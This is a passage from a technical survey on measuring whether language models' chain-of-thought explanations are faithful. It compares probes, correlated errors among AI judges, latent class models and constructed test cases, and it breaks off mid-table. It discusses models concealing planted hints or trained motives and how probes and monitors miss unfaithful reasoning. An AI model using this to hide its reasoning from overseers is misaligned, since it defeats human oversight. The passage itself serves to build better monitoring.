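Zaman and Srivastava tested whether different probes agree about individual explanations, using three small models, three question sets and three types of hint. The hint probe flagged at least 80% of explanations in every combination. They then ran the filler and unlearning probes on the flagged explanations. For Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning cleared at least half of those it could test, for every question set and hint type. For Gemma 3 4B, the filler probe cleared more explanations and unlearning cleared fewer. Zaman and Srivastava take these differences as evidence that no single metric fully captures faithfulness.

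The comparison leaves out the explanations that passed the hint probe. If half of those would also have passed the unlearning probe, the two probes are unrelated. If nearly all would have passed, the probes agree more often than chance and could be noisy measures of the same property. A latent class model needs the counts for all four combinations of results.

### Training a model towards one metric

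Sun and colleagues used a different approach, which they call FaithMATE. If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. The procedure was as follows:

1. Sample 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them all with one metric, and pick out the highest and lowest.
3. Train the model either to imitate the best chains or to prefer them to the worst.
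4. Score the trained model's new chains with all six metrics.

The six metrics were the four kinds of damage to the text, unlearning, and CC-SHAP. The researchers used CC-SHAP only for scoring. They left out planted hints because the results of that test depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement of the hint. They repeated the procedure with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic).

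| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A text-damage metric | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The five other metrics, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The five other metrics, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| A text-damage metric | Another text-damage metric, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A text-damage metric | Another text-damage metric, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

If training on one metric had no systematic effect on another, about half of the cases would improve by chance. In all five rows, more than half improved, but the gains were small, averaging 0.013 with the first kind of training and 0.020 with the second, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

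Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently to other metrics. The evidence for this is thin. Training on unlearning improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on text damage improved unlearning in 40 of 48 (83%). The 55 cases exclude five results from one model that did very badly on LogiQA after training on unlearning. Including them would lower the figure to 48 of 60 (80%).

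The results within the text-damage family are more relevant to pooling. Truncation and filler tokens behaved like two measures of one thing, since training on either improved the other in 20 of 24 cases. But training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. The researchers suggest this is because the paraphrase metric rewards an unchanged answer, while the other three reward a changed one. They describe the text-based metrics as "a family of related but distinct properties".

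#### What the gains consist of

Even a consistent gain on two metrics does not prove that they measure the same property, because training may have improved something else that affects both. Exercise, for example, tends to lower both weight and blood pressure, though these are different properties.

Sun and colleagues read the chains whose scores had risen most and found that many of the gains shared by several metrics came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Such agreement is a likely candidate for the property these metrics share. For example, one question asked which wheel would stop a car quickest. Before training, the model's reasoning supported dry brake pads, but its answer was the option with wet ones. After training, the answer was the same, but the reasoning now included the false claim that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The truncation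 score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning supports the answer better, but nothing shows that the false claim led the model to choose wet pads.

Some other gains seem to have little to do with faithfulness. In eight chains that improved greatly only on the inserted-mistake metric, training had mainly removed redundant text, and their average length fell from 899 to 730 characters.

Of the 20 explanations that improved most on unlearning, only one to three were also among the 20 that improved most on each text-damage metric. So scores on the two families of metrics can improve together on average even when different explanations improve most on each. A latent class model depends on agreement between metrics about individual explanations. Sun and colleagues say they did not test whether any of the metrics is valid.

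### Disagreement without any error

Probes of one property can disagree because they are noisy. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard criteria can disagree even when nobody makes a measurement error. Their example has a model with four input features, which we can think of as parts of a loan application. The model's score for refusing the loan is 20. Removing income lowers it by 12, removing debts by 3, removing the applicant's job by 2 and removing card balances by 1. The features also interact, so pairs of features behave less predictably:

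| Features kept | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| Income and debts | 1 |
| Debts and job | 7 |
| Job and card balances | 6 |
| Income and card balances | 5 |

Each of three explanations assigns an importance to every feature, and the two features with the highest importance are its stated reasons. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the stated reasons remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed. Infidelity, the third criterion, is the average squared difference between the importance assigned to each feature and the drop in the score when that feature alone is removed.

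| Importance of income, debts, job, cards | Stated reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, debts | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Debts, job | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Job, cards | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The first has a perfect infidelity score but scores worst on the other two. The second and third swap places depending on whether we ask if the stated reasons are enough to support the refusal or if the refusal depends on them. The numbers are exact, so more data would not reduce the disagreement between the criteria.

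Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of such disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share an incomplete idea and fill in the gaps differently. Or they may agree completely on what to measure but use instruments with different errors. A latent class model is designed for the third situation, but Shanklin and colleagues think the second best describes the criteria they studied.

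They support this by rewriting eight published criteria in a common form. All eight compare the model's scores on the original input and on altered inputs. The criteria differ in how they interpret the explanation, which altered inputs they use, and how they combine the results. The phrase "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" does not settle these choices, because a list of features could mean "the decision depended on these" or "these were enough for the decision".

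This analysis covers lists and rankings of features, not chains of thought, and it leaves out tests that alter the model. The same ambiguity seems to exist in chains of thought. A reader might take one to mean that the written steps led to the answer, or that the text leaves out nothing important. The filler probe gives evidence about the first reading, and the hint probe about the second.

### What pooling would do in each case

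Pooling the probes helps if they are noisy measures of one property, as in the running example. If they measure different properties, the result depends on which probes the overseer happens to choose. Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanations omit the model's main reason, 300 are idle, meaning the text had no influence on the answer, and 150 of these have both faults. Probes A and B detect omissions, while C and D detect idle text. Each has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for its own target, and their errors are independent.

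| Probes pooled | Prevalence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 30% | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.75 | |
| A, C and D | 30% | 0.45, 0.75 | | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 |

In the first row, the class is omission, and C looks poor because it was built to detect something else. In the second row, the class is idle text, and A looks poor. Both models fit perfectly. An overseer who saw only one row might discard a good probe, and could not tell from the counts which fault the 30% referred to.

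Using all four probes does not solve this. The counts would fit a class of omissions, with C and D sharing errors, or a class of idle texts, with A and B sharing errors, equally well. Whether two probes share an error therefore depends on the target. For example, if truncation and filler tokens both flag an accurate explanation of an easy question, both are wrong when the target is unfaithfulness but right when it is idle text.

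If three probes each test for a different fault, the model's "unfaithful" class may not correspond to any of those faults. Suppose each fault affects 30% of explanations, each pair of faults occurs together in 15%, and all three occur together in 10%. The model would estimate that 23% of explanations are unfaithful, but 55% have at least one fault, 25% have at least two, and 10% have all three.

Doctors can study a condition this way even if it isn't one simple physical fact. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* describes a plan to use latent classes for sepsis, a complex response to infection with no gold standard, and compares the task to how psychologists study intelligence or trust. Faithfulness might be a similar construct, but the probes would have to give reasonably consistent results on individual cases, and the evidence so far suggests that probes from different families don't.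 Truncation and filler tokens are better candidates for pooling, but both measure only whether the answer depends on the text.

### Fixing the claim first

Denwood and colleagues advise researchers to start from the condition they care about and choose tests to match, ideally before collecting any data. For explanations, this means writing down one claim, such as "the hint changed the answer and the text hides it", and using only probes of that claim.

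This claim has two parts. To check the first, researchers can ask the question many times with and without the hint. To check the second, they need readers, human or automated, who follow one written definition of an acknowledgement. As Young's classifiers showed, two readers with different definitions are testing different claims. The filler and unlearning probes test whether the text, or a fact stated in it, influences the answer. They don't test this claim, because a text that omits the hint, like the invented argument about the electrical path, can still have that influence. CC-SHAP may not test it either, because a justification written to fit the hinted answer may depend heavily on the hint without mentioning it.

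The choice of claim should depend on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues give an example based on the notices US lenders send to explain a refusal. An applicant has a short credit history and high use of existing credit, which add 4 points to a risk score together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One proposed method divides joint effects equally, so it assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, and ranks missed payments and enquiries as the two main reasons. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

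The method's answer is reasonable if the claim is that these factors contributed the largest shares, but wrong if the claim is that correcting them would help most. A regulator would have to decide which claim a notice makes before asking how many notices are unfaithful.

An overseer who fixes the claim gets a narrower result, such as the share of explanations that hide a planted hint, and would need a separate estimate for every other claim. Fixing the claim also makes independent errors harder to get, because probes of one narrow claim tend to work alike. Probes that work in very different ways are less likely to share errors but more likely to measure different things. Two judges who read the same chain of thought can share errors, like two egg counts on the same stool sample. The class they identify may be closer to "the text seems to hide the hint" than to "the text hides the hint",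 and both judges will then look more accurate than they are.

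## Whether AI-based probes make the same mistakes

Several of the probes end with a language model judging a text. An overseer could use models from different companies, hoping that models with different training will make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this on other judging tasks, where human labels show which verdicts are wrong.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine language models from seven developers and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The models erred on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

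Kohli then calculated how strongly the errors of each two judges were correlated, and the mean correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of votes for a panel of *k* judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation).

The average of *k* independent verdicts has a variance *k* times smaller than that of a single verdict. Here, correlated errors multiply the variance of the average by 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the panel of nine is equivalent to only 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with similar correlations would barely help, because this number can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

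The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. To estimate how accurate a panel of independent judges would be, Kohli simulated each judge's votes separately, using that judge's error rates on pairs with the same label and a similar level of human disagreement. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges of this quality would be unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Shared errors do the most harm when every judge clears an explanation, because an overseer would be tempted to trust it most then.

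Ambiguous sentences do not explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of such sentences, which would make the correlation look higher than it is. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

For a latent class model, the relevant correlation is the one among cases with the same true state, and conditional independence requires it to be zero. By Kohli's figures, the panel was equivalent to 1.85 independent votes on pairs whose correct label was "contradiction" and 2.40 on "neutral" pairs, which implies correlations of 0.48 and 0.34.

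#### Does variety help?

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The correlation averaged 0.39 for pairs from different developers and 0.44 for pairs from the same one. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so replacing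 every judge with a more accurate model may make the verdicts better but less independent.

These percentages do not apply directly to probes. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so two judges that are both wrong must agree. For probes, it matters whether judges are wrong on the same cases. Kim and colleagues measured something closer to this when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their regression gives an error correlation of about 0.65. That is probably too high because they measured errors against human ratings, so a mistaken human rating counts as an error for every model that disagrees with it.

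Other panels have made somewhat less correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.21 for ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of chatbot responses, which makes the ten worth 3.5 independent votes. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.44 on a sample from the same benchmark, so the choice of judges affects the correlation even if the choice of company does not.

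None of these tasks involves judging whether an explanation is faithful, so we can only infer that judges of faithfulness also share errors. The inference is reasonable because an overseer would use the same kinds of models, but how much they share is unknown. Judges that check whether an explanation acknowledges a hint might do better than Kohli's panel if the acknowledgements are explicit, or worse if the texts are long and the definition is hard to apply.

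#### Weighting the judges

Kohli also tried replacing the majority vote with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. On the main dataset, the algorithm was right 70.7% of the time and the majority vote 72.0%. The algorithm's best result was on another dataset, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 10.5% of the gap between the actual panel and a simulated independent one. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires human labels, closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets.

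This fits the running example, where the independence model gave too much credit to the two probes that shared errors.

### Asking one judge many times

An easier way to get several verdicts is to ask one model the same question repeatedly, since its answers vary at random. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with seven open-weight models. With each of three prompts, each model judged ten times whether each of 250 responses to reasoning questions agreed with the reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula above, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

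The paper proposes a beta-binomial latent class model to allow for this. The data are the number of "yes" ratings for each item. The simplest latent class model assumes that every item in a class has the same chance of a "yes". The beta-binomial model gives each item its own chance, drawn from a beta distribution around the average for its class, so that some items are consistently misjudged. It estimates the prevalence, the two error rates and one correlation, and needs these assumptions:

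- The correlation is the same in both classes.
- The judge is better than chance (J is above zero).
- Each item has at least five ratings, or at least three if the correlation is already known.

The estimates were compared with human labels in 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and question set. The statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate (the sum of the two error rates) every time, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the rate of false "yes" ratings never contained the right value. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19 of 21 cases on the balanced set and 12 of 21 on the harder one. Most of the misses on the harder set involved judges that were no better than chance.

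The improvement on the balanced set came with wide intervals for this rate, averaging 0.53, more than half of the possible range. The model also performs poorly when ratings are almost identical. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25, it underestimated that rate by 0.10 when the correlation was 0.75 and by 0.19 when it was 0.90. With the benchmark's own prompt, four of the seven models had correlations above 0.8.

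#### The running example with correlated judges

The beta-binomial model also offers a way to see what correlations like Kohli's would do to the running example. Suppose all three probes keep their sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, but their errors have a correlation of 0.4 within each class, in the pattern that the model describes. An overseer who applied the three-probe formulas would get the right-hand column:

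| | True value | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 31% |
| Sensitivity of each probe | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Specificity of each probe | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that an explanation is unfaithful if all three probes clear it | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an explanation is unfaithful if all three probes flag it | 91% | over 99.9% |

The prevalence estimate is nearly right, but the sensitivity and specificity estimates are moderately wrong. The dangerous error for an overseer who relies on cleared explanations is in the fourth row, where the true risk is about 39 times the estimate. The wrong estimates fit the counts exactly, as they did when only two probes shared errors.

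If the overseer knew how correlated the probes' errors were, three probes would be enough to correct the estimates. Otherwise, it would take five probes, all equally accurate and with equally correlated errors. Those conditions are plausible for repeated runs of one judge, but not for a mixture of hint tests, text damage and unlearning.

### Separating quality from other shared influences

Judges may share errors because something besides quality affects them all, such as a preference for long answers. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate these influences, which they call confounders, along with the quality itself. The method, which first appeared at a workshop in 2025, starts from a table of scores with a row for each item and a column for each judge. It works in three stages:

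1. Calculate how each two judges' scores are related when the scores of all the other judges are held fixed.
2. Split these relationships into direct links between a few pairs of judges and broad patterns that a small number of hidden factors could produce.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality, and combine the scores to estimate it for each item.

A second version, for yes-or-no qualities, uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once the quality and the confounder are fixed. It then estimates how the judges behave for each combination of quality and confounder from the three-way agreement between the groups, much as the three-probe formulas use triple flags.

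The method assumes that there are few direct links and, in the second version, that three suitable groups of judges exist. It also needs a rule for deciding which factor represents quality, because the factors are unlabeled. By default, it chooses the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, but researchers can use a small set of human ratings instead.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models as judges. The first version was the most accurate method on all six datasets with numerical scores, with up to 26.8% less error than a majority vote. On six datasets with two-way choices, the second version always beat the majority vote, but the first version and the Dawid-Skene algorithm each did worse than the majority vote on three. On two of those datasets, the Dawid-Skene algorithm was right only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority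 vote.

These gains are larger than any Kohli found with stable methods. Kohli argues that confounder-aware methods face the same limit, because judges from the same family are hardly more correlated than judges from different families. But the confounders in CARE need not be families. In one dataset of peer reviews, CARE identified a factor that had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. Kohli did not test CARE on the nine judges, so whether the limit applies to it is still unknown.

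CARE's weak point for faithfulness probes is its default rule for recognizing quality. If an overseer pooled results from truncation, inserted mistakes and filler tokens, the strongest shared factor might well be how easy the question is, and CARE would report it as faithfulness. The main experiments also score the combined verdicts but not each judge's estimated error rates, which an overseer would need to defend a prevalence figure.

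*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, which gives each pair of judges a term that can vary with which of the two labels is true. Its equations have the same form as the log-linear models used in medicine, so an overseer would probably have the same trouble telling from unlabelled data which pairs share errors.

### What researchers have measured among faithfulness probes

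There does not seem to be a published table of error correlations for faithfulness probes. To make one, researchers would need verdicts from several probes on the same explanations, and labels they could trust.

The closest evidence on this question comes from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought from four models and the researchers ran 11 detection methods on them. The experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges therefore applies, and a language model that looks for the same signs may repeat the experts' mistakes, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

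Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to study what the methods detect. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language-model judge scored 0.78. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, higher than any of the algorithmic methods they compared it with.

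The correctness of the answer could therefore be a shared cause of errors. In the version of the benchmark that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. The judge also tended to rate chains with wrong answers as more suspect, although it wasn't told which answers were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the experts could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced their labels. The judge scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. No algorithmic method did detectably better than chance on the wrong ones.

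A damage probe that removes one reasoning step at a time scored 0.35, which is worse than chance. It gave its lowest faithfulness scores to faithful chains that led to correct answers, probably because a model that can solve a problem can replace a missing step. If the judge flags too many explanations with wrong answers and this probe flags too many with right ones, their false flags will tend to fall on different explanations. A shared cause, in this case whether the answer is correct, can therefore make errors negatively as well as positively dependent.

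#### A judge and a reading of the model's internals

Angdembay and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the expert labels from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They compared this classifier with the judge on 144 chains from Llama 3.1 8B that ended in wrong answers. Their outputs had a correlation of just 0.05. The judge alone scored 0.60 on these chains, the classifier scored 0.66, and a simple average of their outputs scored 0.70.

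This is the most encouraging result for an overseer who wants independent probes, but it is easy to overrate because two unrelated random number generators would also have a correlation near zero. Shared errors would show up as a correlation higher than the detectors' accuracy alone would produce. If the scores follow bell curves, two detectors this weak would have a correlation of about 0.05 even if their errors were independent, so the result is what we would expect from independent errors. But with only 144 chains, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.21, so the data cannot rule out a modest amount of shared error. They also come from only one model and one judge.

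Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence about unlearning and text damage by using each metric to select the most faithful of 40 chains for each question. Unlearning and a text-damage metric selected the same chain 15% to 25% of the time. Random choices among 40 different chains would match 2.5% of the time, so the two kinds of metric agree more often than chance but usually select different chains. Without labels, we cannot tell whether they agree because both detect faithfulness or because both score some other feature of the text highly.

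### Which probes might err independently

Two probes are most likely to err independently if they share no steps. By this standard, unlearning and a judge that reads the text are a good pair. The judge reads the same text even if unlearning fails to remove a fact or the model has another route to the answer, and unlearning is unaffected if the judge misreads a sentence.

But some features of an explanation can mislead both probes, for different reasons. A long chain is more likely to pass the unlearning probe by accident, and its detail may also persuade a judge. Fluent rationalizations are a more serious problem. The invented argument about the electrical path, described earlier, might well pass the unlearning probe. A judge that was not told about the professor's hint might also accept the argument as faithful, because it leads to the answer.

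The damage depends on how concentrated such cases are. Suppose two probes each miss 20% of unfaithful explanations and err independently apart from one shared cause:

| Shared cause | Missed by each probe: affected cases | Missed by each probe: other cases | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects half of the cases mildly | 28% | 12% | 0.04 |
| Affects a fifth of the cases strongly | 68% | 8% | 0.36 |

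In the second row, the covariance between the two probes' misses is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.68 − 0.08)² = 0.0576. Dividing this by 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of each probe's misses, gives a correlation of 0.36. A probe that edits weights and one that reads text could therefore share errors almost as much as two of Kohli's judges, even though the two probes have no component in common.

The effect of question difficulty is less predictable. A model that knows a subject well has more ways to reach the answer, so unlearning is more likely to flag a faithful explanation as unfaithful. The model's explanation is also more likely to be correct and clear, so a judge is less likely to flag it. If that is right, the two probes would tend to wrongly flag explanations on different questions, unlearning on easier ones and the judge on harder ones.

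The other plausible pairs have their own possible links:

| Pair | Why the errors might be independent | What could still link them |
|---|---|---|
| Text judge and activation classifier | One reads words and the other reads internal numbers | Training the classifier on labels from people or models that read the same text |
| Text judge and CC-SHAP | CC-SHAP measures the influence of input words and needs no reader | Long passages of background that hide a brief acknowledgement |
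| Unlearning and paired questions | One edits the model and the other only compares its answers | Facts that the model only half knows, which make its answers unstable |

The text judge and the activation classifier look like the best pair at present. Both can test the same narrow claim, such as whether a chain of thought hides a hint that changed the answer, whereas unlearning tests a different claim. They are also the only pair whose shared errors have been measured directly, though only on a small scale. An overseer would still need a third probe of the same claim, or two sets of explanations that differ in how often the claim is true but on which the probes have the same error rates.

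If a cause of shared errors is known, the overseer can analyse the affected cases separately, for example by fitting one model to explanations of right answers and another to explanations of wrong ones. This only corrects for causes that someone has thought of and can measure. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting sentence pairs into three levels of human disagreement, which accounted for only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

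## Explanations whose faithfulness is known by construction

An overseer can learn more about a probe's errors by running it on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. A developer can create such cases by altering a model or choosing a task so that only one account of the answer can be true. Doctors checking a diagnostic test can seldom create a patient with a known disease in the same way.

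Researchers can also use expert labels, such as those in FaithCoT-Bench, where Shen and colleagues allowed experts to answer "uncertain". These labels depend on what the experts could see in the text, whereas the label of a constructed case depends on whether the construction worked, which researchers can partly check.

### Editing a fact the model relies on

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?". They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

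A counting task works the same way. When asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, an ordinary model should output two, counting "grape" and "kiwifruit". A model edited to classify countertops as fruits and grapes as furniture should also output two, but by counting "countertop" and "kiwifruit".

These labels are reliable only if the edits work. The main method states the new fact in the prompt, while an alternative, MEMIT, changes the model's weights. To check an edit, the researchers test whether the supposedly faithful explanation is less surprising to the edited model than the false one. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half of the pairs in a task that changed countries' capitals. The models had probably learned the real capitals too well, and the researchers consider their main results for that task unreliable.

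Even a successful edit is stronger evidence that the false explanation is unfaithful than that the true one is faithful. A model successfully edited to represent Rihanna as a researcher might still answer no because it tends to answer no in general, in which case neither explanation would be faithful.

#### How the probes did

The measure that gives the method its name, causal diagnosticity, is the share of pairs in which a probe gives the faithful explanation the better score. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. For a probe that only flags or clears, this has a simple relation to the J of earlier sections (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1):

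diagnosticity = ½ + J/2.

A pair scores 1 if the probe flags only the false explanation, 0 if it flags only the faithful one, and 0.5 otherwise. The probes in the running example, with a J of 0.70, would score 0.85.

The next table gives results for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and excludes the unreliable task. The graded version of each probe measures how much the answer's probability changes after the damage, and the yes-or-no version records only whether the answer changes. We calculated J from Zaman and Srivastava's yes-or-no results.

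| Probe | Graded diagnosticity: facts, counting, multi-step | J of yes-or-no version: facts, counting, multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.76, 0.57, 0.47 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.02 |
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.63, 0.68 | 0.00, −0.11, −0.01 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.53, 0.61, 0.54 | −0.01, 0.03, −0.03 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.14, 0.06, 0.02 |

The four probes were nearly useless as yes-or-no tests on these cases. The likely reason is the same as for easy questions. The edited fact is still in the prompt after the probe damages the explanation, so the model gives the same answer whichever explanation it had. This is a problem for pooling because the latent class models described so far use yes-or-no verdicts, which provide no information when a probe's J is zero.

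The graded filler probe did much better, and Zaman and Srivastava rank it best overall. An overseer could turn its scores into verdicts with a different cut-off, but the verdicts might be less accurate than its diagnosticity of 0.83 suggests. Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same question, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. An overseer usually has only one explanation per question and would have to apply the same cut-off to easy and hard questions.

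The pairs are also artificial. The researchers wrote most of the explanations from templates because the models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact. And the method cannot score the planted-hint probe, which needs the model to write a new explanation after the prompt changes. For explanations that name concepts, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark based on structural counterfactuals, in which an explicit causal model determines what would change if one fact were different.

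### Tasks that need written reasoning

Another approach is to choose a task that the model cannot do without writing down its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR took maths problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the expected answer as the length of a certain Latin phrase plus 4,002.

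Two checks support the label. First, if the model now gets the problem right, it presumably used the clue, because all the answers are whole numbers and lucky guesses are unlikely. Lucky guesses are common with multiple-choice questions. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on a second try without any clue. Second, the researchers asked each model to decode the clue and answer immediately, without reasoning. If it gave the right number at most 1% of the time, they concluded that it needed the written reasoning.

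Of the 21,272 responses they collected to clues of this kind, only three plausibly failed both to show the model's main steps and to mention the clue. This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which doing either is enough. A model that showed every step of the decoding but gave a false source for the numbers would pass. Under a strict definition, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

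METR adds that the three labels may be wrong, because the model could have solved the original problem. Ten failures do not rule this out, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60).

The study is good evidence that models write out their reasoning when they need the text to reason. An overseer could estimate a probe's specificity under the relaxed definition by running it on the 21,269 other responses, but the three doubtful cases are not enough to estimate its sensitivity. The unfaithful explanations would have to come from cases with easy clues, which the models often used without mentioning them.

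It is also unclear how long clues will remain usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time until the researchers wrote a special prompt, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 uses clues substantially less than earlier models did. The Redwood Research replication, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes that such results make these tests obsolete.

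### Planting a motive

Researchers can also train a model to have a motive they chose. Its explanations are then unfaithful whenever that motive determines an answer and the explanation gives another reason. In a similar experiment, described earlier, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) rewarded models for choosing wrong answers. The researchers knew what the training favoured, and the models' behaviour showed that the training had worked.

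Those labels are strong because the motive favoured wrong answers, which the models would seldom have chosen otherwise. The labels would be weaker if the motive favoured answers that the models often give anyway. For example, if a trained model chooses a favoured option 90% of the time and an untrained copy chooses it 30% of the time, about a third of the trained model's choices of that option would probably have been the same without the motive. A researcher who labelled every explanation of those choices that omits the motive as unfaithful would be wrong about many of them.

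METR discusses "model organisms", models built to show a particular kind of reasoning, as a possible source of ground truth, but warns that training a model to hide its reasoning can teach it new ways of hiding instead of revealing the ones it already had. A probe could therefore be less sensitive on such a model than on ordinary models. It could also be more sensitive if the planted motive were crude and easy to spot.

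### What a few verified cases add

*On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008) reports a large statistical benefit from including known cases. For an unverified explanation, the probability of its verdicts is a sum of two terms, one for each class. For a verified one, only the term for the true class remains, so the case gives direct evidence about error rates in that class.

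In the running example with shared errors, the independence model estimated that 98% of the explanations that A and B flagged and C cleared were unfaithful, but the true figure was 55%. If the overseer verifies 40 of these explanations, the model predicts that 39 will be unfaithful, but only about 22 will be. That difference is far too large to be chance, so verifying 40 cases can reveal an error that a million extra verdicts would not. About 8% of all explanations show this pattern of verdicts, so a random sample of 500 would include roughly 40 of them.

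Verified cases also show which of the two classes is "unfaithful", so the overseer no longer has to assume that the probes are better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with the repeated AI ratings described in the last section. Revealing the human labels for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to 3 where the judge was better than chance, and from 27 points to 4 where it was not.

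Those gains somewhat overstate how much labels would help in practice. The researchers chose the labelled items so that the share of correct responses among them nearly matched the share in the whole set, which requires already knowing the answers. They acknowledge that a random sample would help less. The labels also did not make the model better at classifying the remaining items. Knowing that one explanation is unfaithful does little to help classify another whose verdicts are ambiguous.

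### Which cases to verify

An overseer may verify mainly the explanations that a probe flags, because problems seem to be there. If the overseer then treats the verified cases as a fair sample of all explanations, the estimated error rates will be wrong. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

Take the 1,000 explanations of the running example. Suppose the overseer verifies all 310 that probe A flags and a random tenth of the 690 that it clears:

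| | Unfaithful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all verified | 240 | 70 |
| Cleared, a tenth verified | 6 | 63 |

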